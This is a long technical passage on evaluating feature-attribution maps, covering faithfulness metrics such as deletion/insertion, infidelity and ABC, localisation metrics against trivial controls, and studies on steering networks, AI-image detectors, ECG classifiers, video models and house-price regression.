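Infidelity has its own weakness, because the choice of changes largely decides which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values for removing sets of features with a particular weighting. If occlusion has the lowest infidelity, that may show little more than that the test removed features one at a time. Evaluators therefore need to justify their choice of changes by how people will use the map.

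Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) added a check on the size of the attributions to the deletion and insertion tests in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*. In their insertion version, one curve tracks the model's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as pixels are restored. A second curve tracks the share of the map's total attribution that the restored pixels hold. The score is the area under the first curve minus the average gap between the two.

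On a photo of a warplane, a noisy map scored higher than a cleaner one on an ordinary insertion test, 0.992 to 0.975. The metric from Walker and colleagues subtracts a penalty, which was 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the cleaner one, because the noisy map spread its attribution over many pixels that hardly affected the output. After the penalty, the cleaner map scored higher, 0.908 to 0.809. Walker and colleagues count this reversal as a success partly because the cleaner map looks sharper, which is a judgement about appearance. Their metric also uses absolute attributions and rescales both curves, so it would not detect the road's wrong sign or the doubled scores in the house example.

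When features interact, even well-defined tests can favor different maps. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so a map with exactly those scores has zero infidelity for single removals. A test of which features are enough to keep the output high favors a map that ranks the second and third features highest, because those two alone give an output of 7, while the first and second give only 1. A test of which features the output depends on favors a map that ranks the third and fourth highest, because removing them lowers the output to 1, while removing the first and second lowers it only to 6.

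None of the three tests is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation should claim, and that this should depend on how the explanation will be used. For example, a credit refusal that lists a few reasons without amounts doesn't indicate how much each one mattered. This weakens any general statement that one attribution method is more faithful than another, but evaluators can still get a definite answer once they specify the claim.

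### What a particular edit would do

A map can correctly show the order, direction and size of the effects of removing features, and still mislead someone who wants to change a feature by a different amount. For Sarpong and Commey's flattening curve, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the Integrated Gradients score at x = 1 is 0.993, which is exactly what the output loses when x drops to 0. Halving x lowers the output by only 0.075, although a user might expect a drop of about half the score. Doubling x raises the output by less than 0.01.

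An Integrated Gradients score isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of halving or doubling an input, so the user who reads it that way is misreading it. The plain gradient is no more reliable for this purpose. Its value of 0.034 implies that halving x lowers the output by 0.017, which is less than a quarter of the actual drop.

Testing this claim means writing down the forecast, making the edit and comparing the forecast with the resulting output. It is the most demanding of the four because the forecast has to be right for the edit the user has in mind, and no result about complete removal can guarantee that.

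### Shifting the road in front of a steering network

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested their maps on a regression model by moving what the maps highlighted. The model, NVIDIA's PilotNet, takes an image from a car's front camera and outputs a steering command, 1/r, where r is the turning radius. It learned from images paired with human drivers' steering, and nobody had marked which parts of the images mattered.

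To make a map, they averaged the feature maps in each of the network's five convolutional layers. They enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the one below and multiplied the two, then repeated this down to the input image. The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On a road without markings, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge and left a pedestrian crossing line mostly unhighlighted. A driver would find these highlights reasonable, which makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that the network relied on what they highlighted.

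The researchers selected every pixel whose value in the map was above a threshold and widened the selected areas by 30 pixels, because the network's higher layers respond to large patches of the image. Everything else counted as background. They then shifted the selected areas left or right by various distances while keeping the background still. They repeated this with only the background moving, and again with the whole image moving. For each distance, they took the median change in the steering command over 200 images.

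Shifting the selected areas changed the command in proportion to the distance shifted, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

Moving parts of the image suits this model better than erasing them, because a lane marking's position bears directly on steering. Shifting the whole image also shows how large a change to expect, in the units of the output. Shifting the background tests the low scores, since it should have changed the steering output if the maps had missed something important there.

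A cruder map that covered as much of the road might have done equally well, because Bojarski and colleagues chose the 30-pixel margin empirically and did not try moving other areas of the same size. A median can also hide images on which a map failed. Finally, the maps do not distinguish positive from negative effects, so the result supports a claim about which pixels matter but not about the direction in which each object changes the steering.

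### Changing a property by degrees

Even a correct map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a dog, the model may be using the dog's shape or the colour of its fur, and covering the dog removes both. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change one property and leave the rest of the image in place. They give an image-editing model an instruction such as "darken the fur" and gradually raise the setting that controls how closely it follows the instruction, which produces a series of photos from light fur to dark.

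They run the classifier on every photo in the series and average the absolute rate of change:

expected property gradient magnitude = (1/n) × Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|,

where Iₓ is the photo with the property at level x, F is the model's output and n is the number of levels. A value of 0.01 means that the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. Since random fluctuations also produce a positive value, they compare it with the values from 10,000 random shuffles of the same outputs.

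The intermediate steps matter when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler imagine a model that judges age from a photo of a young person with brown hair. As the hair turns grey, the model may predict an older person, but the predicted age may drop again when the hair is completely white, because some young people dye their hair white. Comparing only the first and last photos would suggest that hair colour hardly matters.

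One test of the method used three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photos, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light dog changed the output of both biased networks, while the network trained on ordinary photos still classified the animal as a dog. Darkening the background didn't change any network's classification.

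The scores on that photo differed less clearly than the networks' answers, at 0.0099 for the ordinary network and about 0.011 for the biased ones. The gap was wider when averaged over all the test photos of dark cats, at 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. Even the tiny effects of the background were statistically significant, so a significant result doesn't mean that a property matters much.

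Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with six attribution methods at predicting whether an edit would change the model's output. For each attribution method, they measured how much the map changed between the original and the edited photo, and predicted a changed output if the difference exceeded the best threshold. On the two biased networks, predictions from the maps were right 57–68% of the time, compared with 82–84% for their score. On skin-lesion classifiers, where the edit added a coloured patch, the figures were 73–80% for the maps and 93–96% for their score.

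The comparison favours the new score, which is computed from the model's outputs on the edited photos and so already contains much of the answer, whereas the attribution methods were tested using only their maps. The test also didn't use a map of the original photo to predict the effect of the edit, so it provides little evidence of how well maps can make that prediction.

Someone has to think of a property before graded edits can test it, and an image-editing model may change more than the instruction asked for. Users can check the edited photos for such errors. In one experiment, Penzel and Denzler avoided these errors by photographing toy animals on a turntable instead. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, gave the correct animal its highest scores when the toy was side-on and its lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera.

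## Whether an annotated region shows what the model used

If annotated regions showed what models use, localisation metrics and intervention-based metrics would mostly agree about which attribution maps are good. Researchers can check this by scoring the same maps both ways. The scores may well disagree because, as Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues note in *Do Explanations Explain?*, a model is not guaranteed to use the same features as people.

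Disagreement between metrics wouldn't by itself show which one is wrong. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested 14 attribution methods on eight datasets and found that the metrics seemed to measure different things, although nearly all the metrics were intervention-based.

A trivial control is a map that does not depend on the model, so it can match what the model uses only by luck. If a metric scores such a map higher than maps from real attribution methods, the metric is probably measuring something other than faithfulness.

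### Seventeen maps of an AI-image detector

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, using a classifier that flags AI-generated photos in marketplace reviews. Marketplaces approve refunds based on such photos, and customers may appeal a rejection, so the researchers asked whether an attribution map could serve as evidence for the verdict.

The study used 200 photos that AI tools had edited, either by inserting an object or by repainting an area. Each photo came with a mask of the area the tool was supposed to change, so nobody had to outline the edits afterwards.

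For the intervention-based metric, they blurred parts of each photo in order of attribution and averaged the drop in the detector's raw score (the AOPC described earlier). For localisation, they compared the attribution maps with the masks. They tested 15 attribution methods and three trivial controls: random noise, a blob at the image centre, and a map of the photo's edges. The edge map depends on the photo but not on the detector.

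They then calculated each map's paired advantage, which is its average drop on a photo minus the random map's drop on the same photo. Pairing matters because any blurring causes a large drop on some photos. Suppose a method and the random map produce drops of 0.9 and 0.7 on one photo, and 0.3 and 0.1 on another. The method's drops differ by 0.6, but its advantage is 0.2 on both photos.

They used a bootstrap to estimate how much the average advantage depended on the choice of photos. They drew 200 photos at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculated the average, and did this 2,000 times. The intervals in the table cover the middle 95% of these averages. A map passes only if its whole interval lies above zero.

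| Map | Deletion advantage over random (95% interval) | Pixel average precision | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Centre blob | +0.037 (−0.055 to +0.098) | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge map | +0.015 (−0.009 to +0.040) | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (+0.139 to +0.220) | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (+0.126 to +0.197) | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 (+0.124 to +0.193) | 0.466 | 0.440 |
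| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 (+0.088 to +0.158) | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Pooling decomposition | +0.045 (+0.019 to +0.073) | 0.138 | 0.240 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to +0.053) | 0.112 | 0.098 |

(Attention rollout combines the network's attention weights across layers. The region ensemble and the pooling decomposition are new methods from the same study. The ensemble scores whole segments of a photo, and the decomposition splits the network's summary of the photo into contributions from its patches.)

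Twelve of the 17 maps beat random noise on the deletion test, but the other two trivial controls, the centre blob and the edge map, did not. These two did far better on localisation. The centre blob had almost the same pixel average precision as the best attribution method, and the edge map hit the mask more often than any method that produced usable maps for all 200 photos. Occlusion had nearly the largest deletion advantage but little more than half the blob's pixel average precision. The pooling decomposition passed the deletion test but matched the masks less well than random noise.

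The two metrics are somewhat related, though. The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.65 between deletion advantage and pixel average precision across 14 attribution methods, leaving out RISE because it had positive attribution on only five photos. Adding the centre blob and the edge map lowers the correlation to about 0.39. Overlap therefore gave some indication of which attribution method was more faithful, but it could not be used to identify a map that ignored the detector.

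The blob did well because many edits were large and central. On the eight photos with the largest edits, it scored 0.925 in pixel average precision, compared with 0.743 for the region ensemble, but on the 58 photos with small edits it scored 0.290, compared with 0.336 for the ensemble. An average over all the photos therefore depends heavily on the mix of edit sizes, which a comparison with random noise alone would not have shown.

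Kuturin and colleagues also ran the deletion test on 60 entirely generated images, where eight of the 17 maps beat random noise. Blurring the centre of these images moved the detector's score less than blurring random areas. A localisation metric cannot be used on such images because the whole image is fake, so there is no particular region that a map should highlight.

The intervals for the deletion results are probably too narrow, because some photos share a background. In a related run, resampling whole scenes instead of single photos widened the intervals by 5% to 64%, although no ranking changed. Testing with blur may also favor occlusion, which builds its maps by blurring patches. On an earlier detector, changing the replacement value reversed the sign of some methods' average advantage. Kuturin and colleagues say that beating a trivial control is necessary but not sufficient for an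 explanation to be faithful.

### When the output barely reacts

The earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photos as real. On those photos, Kuturin and colleagues could compare 13 maps against random noise, and none showed an advantage over it.

A deletion test can rank maps only if removing the right part changes the output more than removing the wrong part. If blurring the edited object lowers a detector's raw score from 2 to −1, but blurring the background leaves it at 2, a map that highlights the object has a clear advantage. If another detector gives the photo a score of −9, and blurring either part leaves the score between −9.1 and −8.9, a perfect map and a useless one will get about the same result. Such an output is called saturated.

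The RISE results showed the problem directly. On the earlier detector, RISE's maps had no positive attribution for exactly the 96 photos that the detector called real.

Saturation also makes the results noisy. The protocol scales outputs using those for the original photo and a fully blurred copy, so small fluctuations can look large when those two outputs are close. This is probably part of the reason the interval for occlusion was about ten times as wide on the earlier detector. Halving the number of photos would widen it much less.

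It may not be the whole explanation. The earlier detector did react to entirely generated images, yet only two of the 13 maps beat random noise on them, about as many as chance would produce over the 26 comparisons. The test can also be useful when a detector classifies an edited photo as real. The later detector still classified 125 of the 200 edited photos as real, but its score changed enough for 12 maps to pass.

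A null result from a deletion test is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's output can change. Evaluators can first blur the whole input to see how much the output changes, and run the test on several random maps to see how much the results vary.

The localisation scores were almost the same for both detectors. Kuturin and colleagues ran the same version of the region ensemble on each detector, using all 368 edited photos in their collection. The earlier detector flagged 19 of the edits and the later one flagged 142, but pixel average precision rose only from 0.471 to 0.486. One reason is that part of the ensemble does not use the detector's verdict. It measures how unusual each patch is according to the image encoder, which both detectors share. Someone who saw only the overlap scores would still have concluded that the maps explained both detectors about equally well.

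### Heartbeats, videos and segmented objects

The two kinds of metric agreed more closely in an older study of heart recordings. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, trained a network to classify eight-second recordings as normal or as containing either of two kinds of premature beat. Every beat in the dataset is labelled, so they used the abnormal beats as the annotated region. For their intervention-based metric, they replaced short windows of the signal with each window's average, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up, then measured the area between the two output curves.

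Grad-CAM ranked first of 11 methods on both the intervention-based metric and intersection over union (IoU). Across all 11, the rank correlation between the two metrics, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.80, but the gaps between methods differed greatly in size from one metric to the other. Integrated Gradients scored almost the same as Grad-CAM on the intervention-based metric (0.885 versus 0.888) but less than half as high on IoU (0.224 versus 0.485).

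The shape of the maps may explain this. Grad-CAM produces a smooth map that can cover a whole beat, while Integrated Gradients may pick out a few sharp points within it. Removing those points can be enough to change the prediction, but a map needs to cover the rest of the beat as well to get a high IoU. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that resolution also affects pointing game scores. When it averaged every map onto the same 16 × 16 grid, the scores of the leading methods moved closer together.

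Suh and colleagues labelled a heart recording abnormal if it contained an abnormal beat, so an accurate network is likely to use the annotated region. This also makes agreement more likely in the heart task than in photo detection, where the traces of AI generation can be spread over the whole image.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on VideoMamba, a network that processes the patches of a video in sequence. The metrics agreed on the best maps but not on the trivial controls. The table shows results for short clips of people handling objects, where annotators had drawn boxes around the hands and objects. The faithfulness gap is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

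| Method | Faithfulness gap | Pointing game | Positive attribution inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.364 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.281 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.205 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Centre control | 0.101 | 0.70 | – |
| Random control | −0.031 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

MambaLRP and READ, both designed for this type of network, led on every measure. But the centre control tied with Integrated Gradients and beat Layer-CAM on the pointing game, although its faithfulness gap was at most half as large as either method's. A pointing-game score of 0.70 therefore doesn't show that an explanation is decent, because a fixed blob can reach it.

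Trędowicz and colleagues also tested which moments the maps highlighted in instructional videos with annotated steps. Layer-CAM's top-scoring frame fell within the annotated step in 18% of clips, compared with 44% for random scores. Yet its ranking of frames did better than random on the insertion and deletion tests, with a gap of 0.063 against −0.018. Layer-CAM gave its highest score to the first frame in 72% of these clips, so its top-scoring frame was a poor guide even though the rest of its ranking contained some information. The centre control, which did well on the position of objects, fell within the annotated step in only 7% of clips, so the best trivial control depends on where the annotated regions tend to lie.

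Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use annotated regions to decide where to intervene. Their models assign a class to every pixel, and they explain a model's average confidence in a class, such as "dog", over the dog's outline. They remove the top-scoring fifth of the pixels inside the outline and measure how far that confidence falls, then do the same for the pixels outside it. They want a large effect inside the outline and a small one outside.

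The test inside the outline checks a causal claim, because a map must find pixels that matter to the model. The penalty for effects outside the outline assumes, as localisation metrics do, that the model uses only the annotated object, but the model may also be using the grass around a dog. Treating such effects as "leakage" makes sense if the aim is a model that relies only on the dog, but then the penalty should apply to the model, not the map.

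Deletion and insertion ranked the maps differently here too. A method that masks squares of the image had the largest effect inside the outline and the smallest outside. But when Sakib and colleagues added its top-scoring pixels to a blank image, the model's confidence rose by only 0.097 on one dataset, compared with 0.281 for a broad gradient-based map.

### What a miss can still reveal

Supporters of localisation metrics can still treat a faithful map that misses the annotated region as a warning about the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives the example of a brain-scan dataset in which information other than the tumour predicts the tumour's type. A model trained on it could be accurate without using the tumour, and a faithful map of that model would highlight something else.

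High overlap would not show that the classifier relies on the tumour alone, because it can use the tumour and the other information together. Like Map A, the heatmap may also cover a lesion that hardly affects the prediction, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns.

Kuturin and colleagues found that their first detector relied heavily on file format. Overlap could not have identified this, because traces of compression can be anywhere in a photo and no annotated object marks them. The detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but the genuine photos in the data were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. The researchers suspected the format was responsible, so they re-saved the generated photos as WebP and ran the detector again. The score fell to 0.7254.

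Overlap is a more useful warning when a separate test has shown that the map is faithful. *Attention Without Grounding* uses three tests. It compares maps with radiologists' outlines, checks whether a map overlaps the annotated box more than it overlaps shifted, distant or resized copies of the box, and checks whether covering the high-scoring patches of the X-ray affects the output. The classifiers trained on X-rays passed all three, while every vision-language model failed at least one.

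Passing all three tests is good evidence that a model uses the disease and that the map shows it. But *Attention Without Grounding* calls a heatmap faithful only if it passes tests of both overlap and causal effect. Under that rule, a correct map of a model that relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray would count as unfaithful. It would be clearer to say that the map is faithful but the model isn't using the disease.

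People may also need plausibility for its own sake. If a map is meant to direct a doctor's attention to a lesion, its overlap with the lesion directly measures how well it does that. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats plausibility as a separate criterion and extends it to tables of patient data, where an evaluator can compare the ranking of risk factors with medical knowledge.

Users may wrongly assume that a highlight shows the model's reason because it points them to the right place. Kuturin and colleagues avoid this by offering their region ensemble as a tool for locating edits, not as an explanation. They did not test whether it helps the people who review appeals.

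*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) measures plausibility and faithfulness separately for a model that outputs a pulse waveform from a video of a face. Plausibility is the share of attribution that falls on skin. To measure faithfulness, the paper divides each map into eight groups of pixels by attribution, masks one group at a time, and measures how much the waveform changes. The pulse slightly changes the skin's colour, so it is reasonable to expect the evidence there, but only the masking shows whether the model uses it.

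### Whether the map, the model or the annotation is at fault

A low overlap score has at least three possible explanations. The map may misrepresent what the model used, the model may rely on something outside the annotated region, or the region may leave out legitimate evidence. Removing the highlighted area and the annotated region separately helps distinguish these explanations. Each removal needs a baseline, which comes from removing random areas of the same size.

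| Effect of removing the highlighted area | Effect of removing the annotated region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The model relies on evidence outside the region, and the map is right to show it |
| Small | Large | The map is wrong |
| Large | Large | The model uses both, and the map misses part of its evidence |
| Small | Small | The output is saturated, or the model has other evidence to fall back on |

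Map B of the house photo belongs in the first row, so its low overlap is a fact about the model and the box.

The case in the last row needs a further test. As in the photo of two dogs, the model may have two pieces of evidence that are each enough on their own. Removing both together would reveal their effect. If the output still changes little, the evaluator should check whether it can change at all.

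When the first row applies, whether the model or the annotation is at fault depends on whether the evidence outside the annotated region will still be reliable where people use the model. Removing parts of the input cannot show which is at fault. A pool is a sensible reason to predict a higher house price, so a box that excludes it is incomplete. But water is a poor reason to call a bird a waterbird if the model will also be used on photos of landbirds near lakes, and its accuracy on such photos would show how serious the problem is.

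Sometimes evaluators can check the annotation itself. Kuturin and colleagues compared photos before and after editing and found that the editing tools had often changed pixels outside the mask. The median share of the changed area outside the mask was 34.5% for one tool and 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two. In 37 of the 368 photos, more of the change fell outside the mask than inside. A map that correctly highlighted the changes outside the mask would score lower for doing so.

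The choice of test cases also affects what a low score means. Suh and colleagues tested the attribution methods only on correct predictions made with more than 90% confidence, so that they would not blame the methods for the network's errors. This removes cases where the network missed the abnormal beat, but a confident, correct prediction can still depend on something outside the annotated region.

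Kuturin and colleagues report that the region ensemble's localisation had a pixel average precision of 0.466 over the photos with usable maps, and 0.200 when they scored every edit the detector missed as zero. The first figure measures how well the maps match the masks, and the second measures how well the detector and its maps work together. An evaluator can't learn from either figure which evidence the detector used.

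Overlap can measure faithfulness if an intervention has first shown that the region matters to the model. For one metric, Gevaert and colleagues modify an image with an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the classifier's answer. If the answer changes, the patch must have caused the change, and the evaluator can calculate the IoU between the patch and the map's highest-scoring pixels. Khakzar and colleagues go further by generating patches on a background of noise, some designed to affect a chosen output and others designed not to. In both cases, the region counts as correct because its effect on the model was measured. However, a method that finds such an artificial pattern may do less well on the subtler evidence in ordinary photos.

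## Scoring interventions when the output is a number

The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues assumes that removing the highlighted parts of an input will lower the output, as it usually does when the output is a classifier's confidence in one class. This assumption fails for the house-price model, where deleting the pool lowers the price from 11 to 7, in tens of thousands of dollars, but deleting the road as well raises it to 10. Deleting the only two features the model uses therefore changes the price by just 1, because their contributions of +4 and −3 nearly cancel.

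An evaluator who looks only at the end of this curve might conclude that neither feature matters. The area under the curve is no more reliable. Deleting the road first takes the price from 11 to 14 and then to 10, which gives a larger area and so a worse score, but the road is the right feature to delete first for someone who wants to know what lowers the price. Dividing by the total change, so that every curve runs between 0 and 1, makes the drop to 7 equal to 400% of the total. If the road lowered the price by 4 instead of 3, the total change would be zero and the evaluator could not divide by it.

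A price of 0 doesn't work as a floor either, because this model never predicts it. Part of the difficulty is that a higher price doesn't mean more support for the original prediction. If the model predicted 11, for example, a change to 14 isn't stronger evidence for 11. Shanklin and colleagues limit their comparison of metrics to outputs where a higher value does mean more support for the result being explained. They note that extending the signed tests to other regression outputs would require deciding which changes count in the explanation's favour.

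### Choosing the value to explain against

Letzgus and colleagues make the choice of a reference value part of the question. A user might ask why an item is worth 1,200 dollars today when it usually sells for 1,000. The function to explain is then

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ,

where ỹ is the reference value, here 1,000.

Their main example is an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the model outputs the higher bid. With a reference value of 0, the first bidder adds 1,100 when alone and 200 when the other has already bid, so the first bidder's Shapley value is the average, 650. The second adds 900 when alone and nothing when the first has already bid, which averages to 450. If the seller won't accept less than 1,000, the reference value becomes 1,000, and the first bidder gets all the credit for the extra 100.

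Turning this into a classification problem, by explaining why the price is above 1,000, loses information about the amount. Letzgus and colleagues point out that many functions cross 1,000 at the same place as the price P, including P²/1000. They all support the same decision, but most of them give the wrong amounts everywhere else.

Subtracting ỹ from the output is not enough to produce the new map. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also need a reference input whose prediction equals ỹ, and many such inputs may exist, each giving a different map. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time, needs no reference input, but the subtraction changes only a constant in the last layer and leaves the map almost unchanged.

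Letzgus and colleagues propose two remedies for this method. One rewrites the network's last layers so that the reference value absorbs the largest activations, which carry the coarse effects. The other retrains the network to predict g directly. They tested both on five small datasets, using Shapley values as the standard. Compared with rescaling the original map, rewriting the layers reduced the mean squared error of the attributions by more than 22%, and retraining reduced it by 17%.

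Changing the reference value visibly changed the attribution map for a model that predicts age from a photo of a face. For a 96-year-old, the map gave positive scores to all the facial features when the reference was 10 years, but mainly highlighted the area around the eyes when it was 80. Both maps can be right, but the second is more useful to someone who wants to know why the model didn't predict 80.

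Retraining can change the model being explained, as Letzgus and colleagues' chemistry example shows. Their first network predicted a molecule's energy, and its maps attributed most of that energy to single atoms. They retrained it against the average energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds, and the new maps showed the bonds much more clearly, as a chemist would want. But when they stretched one bond in a molecule by 0.4 ångströms, the first network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. Subtracting a constant cannot alter the difference between two predictions, so the retrained network must be computing something else, and its maps do not exactly explain the original. Letzgus and colleagues warn that retraining can introduce shortcuts or hide ones that the original model used.

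### Measuring from a straight line

A deletion test needs a complete reference input, with a value for every feature, rather than a single reference value. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) adapted the test to work with any pair of inputs.

Take an input x with n features and a reference input x′. Replace the features of x one at a time with those of x′, and record the output before the first replacement and after each one. The sum of these n + 1 outputs serves as the area under the curve:

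AUC = Σ f(x⁽ʲ⁾), for j from 0 to n,

where x⁽ʲ⁾ is the input after j replacements.

Every curve starts at f(x) and ends at f(x′), whatever the map. A map can take credit only for the route in between, so Hama and colleagues compare the curve with a straight line joining the two ends. After j steps the line's height is f(x) + (j/n)(f(x′) − f(x)). The fraction j/n averages ½ over the n + 1 points, so the average height is halfway between f(x) and f(x′), and the heights add up to (n + 1)/2 · (f(x) + f(x′)). Subtracting this from the AUC gives the area between the curves:

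ABC = AUC − (n + 1)/2 · (f(x) + f(x′)).

Adding a constant to every prediction raises both terms by the same amount, so the ABC needs no natural zero. It also involves no division by the total change, so it still works when f(x) and f(x′) are equal. Its unit is that of the output, and ABC/n can be read as dollars per feature. (Angles need a different measure of distance, because 359° and 1° are only two degrees apart.)

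Replacing a feature can raise or lower the output, so the evaluation needs two runs. One starts with the replacements expected to raise the output most, and the other with those expected to lower it most. The sign of the ABC is reversed in the second run so that a large positive score is good in both. Hama and colleagues call the two runs insertion and deletion, although both go from x to x′. They considered choosing the order according to whether f(x′) is above or below f(x), but that rule fails when the two are equal and treats a tiny rise quite differently from a tiny fall.

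For the house photo, with the house counted as a third feature, the line's heights add up to 4/2 × (11 + 10) = 42.

| Map | Raising order and prices | ABC | Lowering order and prices | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool +4, road −3, house 0 | Road, house, pool: 11, 14, 14, 10 | 7 | Pool, house, road: 11, 7, 7, 10 | 7 |
| Pool +4, road +3, house 0 | House, road, pool: 11, 11, 14, 10 | 4 | Pool, road, house: 11, 7, 10, 10 | 4 |

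The ABC therefore detects the road's wrong sign. Like the original tests, it doesn't detect errors of size.

### What a random order scores

If features don't interact, replacing feature j always changes the output by the same amount, Δⱼ. Number the features in the order of replacement. The change from feature j then appears in the last n − j + 1 of the recorded outputs, and the formula becomes

ABC = Σ ((n + 1)/2 − j) Δⱼ.

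Across random orders, each feature's average position is (n + 1)/2, so every term averages zero. For example, the six possible orders for the house photo have raising scores of 7, 4, 3, −3, −4 and −7, which sum to zero. A positive average over many inputs therefore means that the maps rank features better than chance.

Interactions change this. Suppose replacing two features together has an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. This extra effect appears only after both have been replaced, which in a random order happens on average at position 2(n + 1)/3, past the middle. A negative interaction therefore lowers the curve late, which leaves the early part high and gives random orders a positive raising score on average. The lowering score shifts by the same amount in the other direction, so the sum of the two scores still averages zero. Hama and colleagues suggest using that sum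 when the two tests disagree.

They also give a three-feature case where ordering the features by Shapley value does not maximise the area. Let f(x) = 0, and let replacing features 1, 2 and 3 separately raise the output by 3, 2 and 1. Features 1 and 2 have an interaction of −1.5 (any value between −2 and −1 would work). Shapley values split this interaction equally between them, so the three values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. The final output is 4.5, so the line's heights add up to 4/2 × 4.5 = 9.

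| Order | Outputs | Sum | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (by Shapley value) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

Once feature 1 is in place, feature 2 adds only 0.5, while feature 3 adds 1. The curve follows one order, so a ranking scores better if it puts feature 3 next. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order, including orders where feature 2 comes first and adds its full 2.

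The raising score here averages 1 over all six orders, so a map that scores 1 has done no better than chance. Of the two orders in the table, the Shapley order is worse on the raising test alone but better when an evaluator also runs the lowering test. Run backwards, the Shapley order scores 0.5 and the other scores −0.5, which makes the totals 2.5 and 2.

This conflict cannot arise with two features. It also cannot arise when the output is an increasing function of a sum of separate effects, as in logistic regression, where Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley order has the largest raising area.

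### House prices and particle collisions

Hama and colleagues used the ABC to compare six attribution methods on two regression models. One predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, 36 of which are yes-or-no. The other predicts the invariant mass of a pair of electrons from 16 measurements of a collision at CERN.

They used real data points as reference inputs. For each of 391 test houses, they considered other houses that differed in at least 12 features, kept the 20 most similar, and chose the one whose predicted price differed most. For each of 2,000 test collisions, they chose the reference in the same way, except that it had to differ in all 16 features. Using similar pairs makes inputs that mix features from both less unrealistic, and choosing a large difference in output ensures there is a difference for the map to explain.

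The house prices are in units of 10 million rupees and the masses in gigaelectronvolts (GeV).

| Method | Houses, raising | Houses, lowering | Collisions, raising | Collisions, lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Input × gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
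| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

(DeepLIFT passes differences from the reference input back through the network. Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.)

KernelSHAP's raising score of 0.628 for the houses corresponds to 6.28 million rupees, or about 165,000 rupees per feature. Integrated Gradients did nearly as well with much less computation, using 500 points along a line per explanation compared with KernelSHAP's 120,000 samples. This is a little surprising because most of the housing features are yes-or-no, and Integrated Gradients has to evaluate the model at values between 0 and 1 that no house can have.

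The plain gradient did no better than a random order, and on the houses it did somewhat worse. Hama and colleagues suggest this is because the gradient ignores the reference input. A positive gradient means that increasing a feature would raise the output, but the reference may have a lower value for that feature, in which case the replacement lowers the output. The test measures the effect of a particular change that the gradient doesn't describe, so a low score doesn't show that the gradient is wrong about small changes.

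### Other reference inputs, other winners

Hama and colleagues repeated the comparison for the collisions with two other kinds of reference. In one, they paired collisions at random. In the other, they gave every collision the same reference, which had the average value of each feature. Such a collision cannot exist, because a particle in these data has a charge of +1 or −1 and the average charge is close to zero.

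| Method | Random pairs, raising | Random pairs, lowering | Average, raising | Average, lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 30.4 | 11.8 | 23.5 | 7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.4 | 10.6 | 21.5 | 6.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 26.7 | 11.5 | 21.3 | 7.3 |
| LIME | 27.0 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
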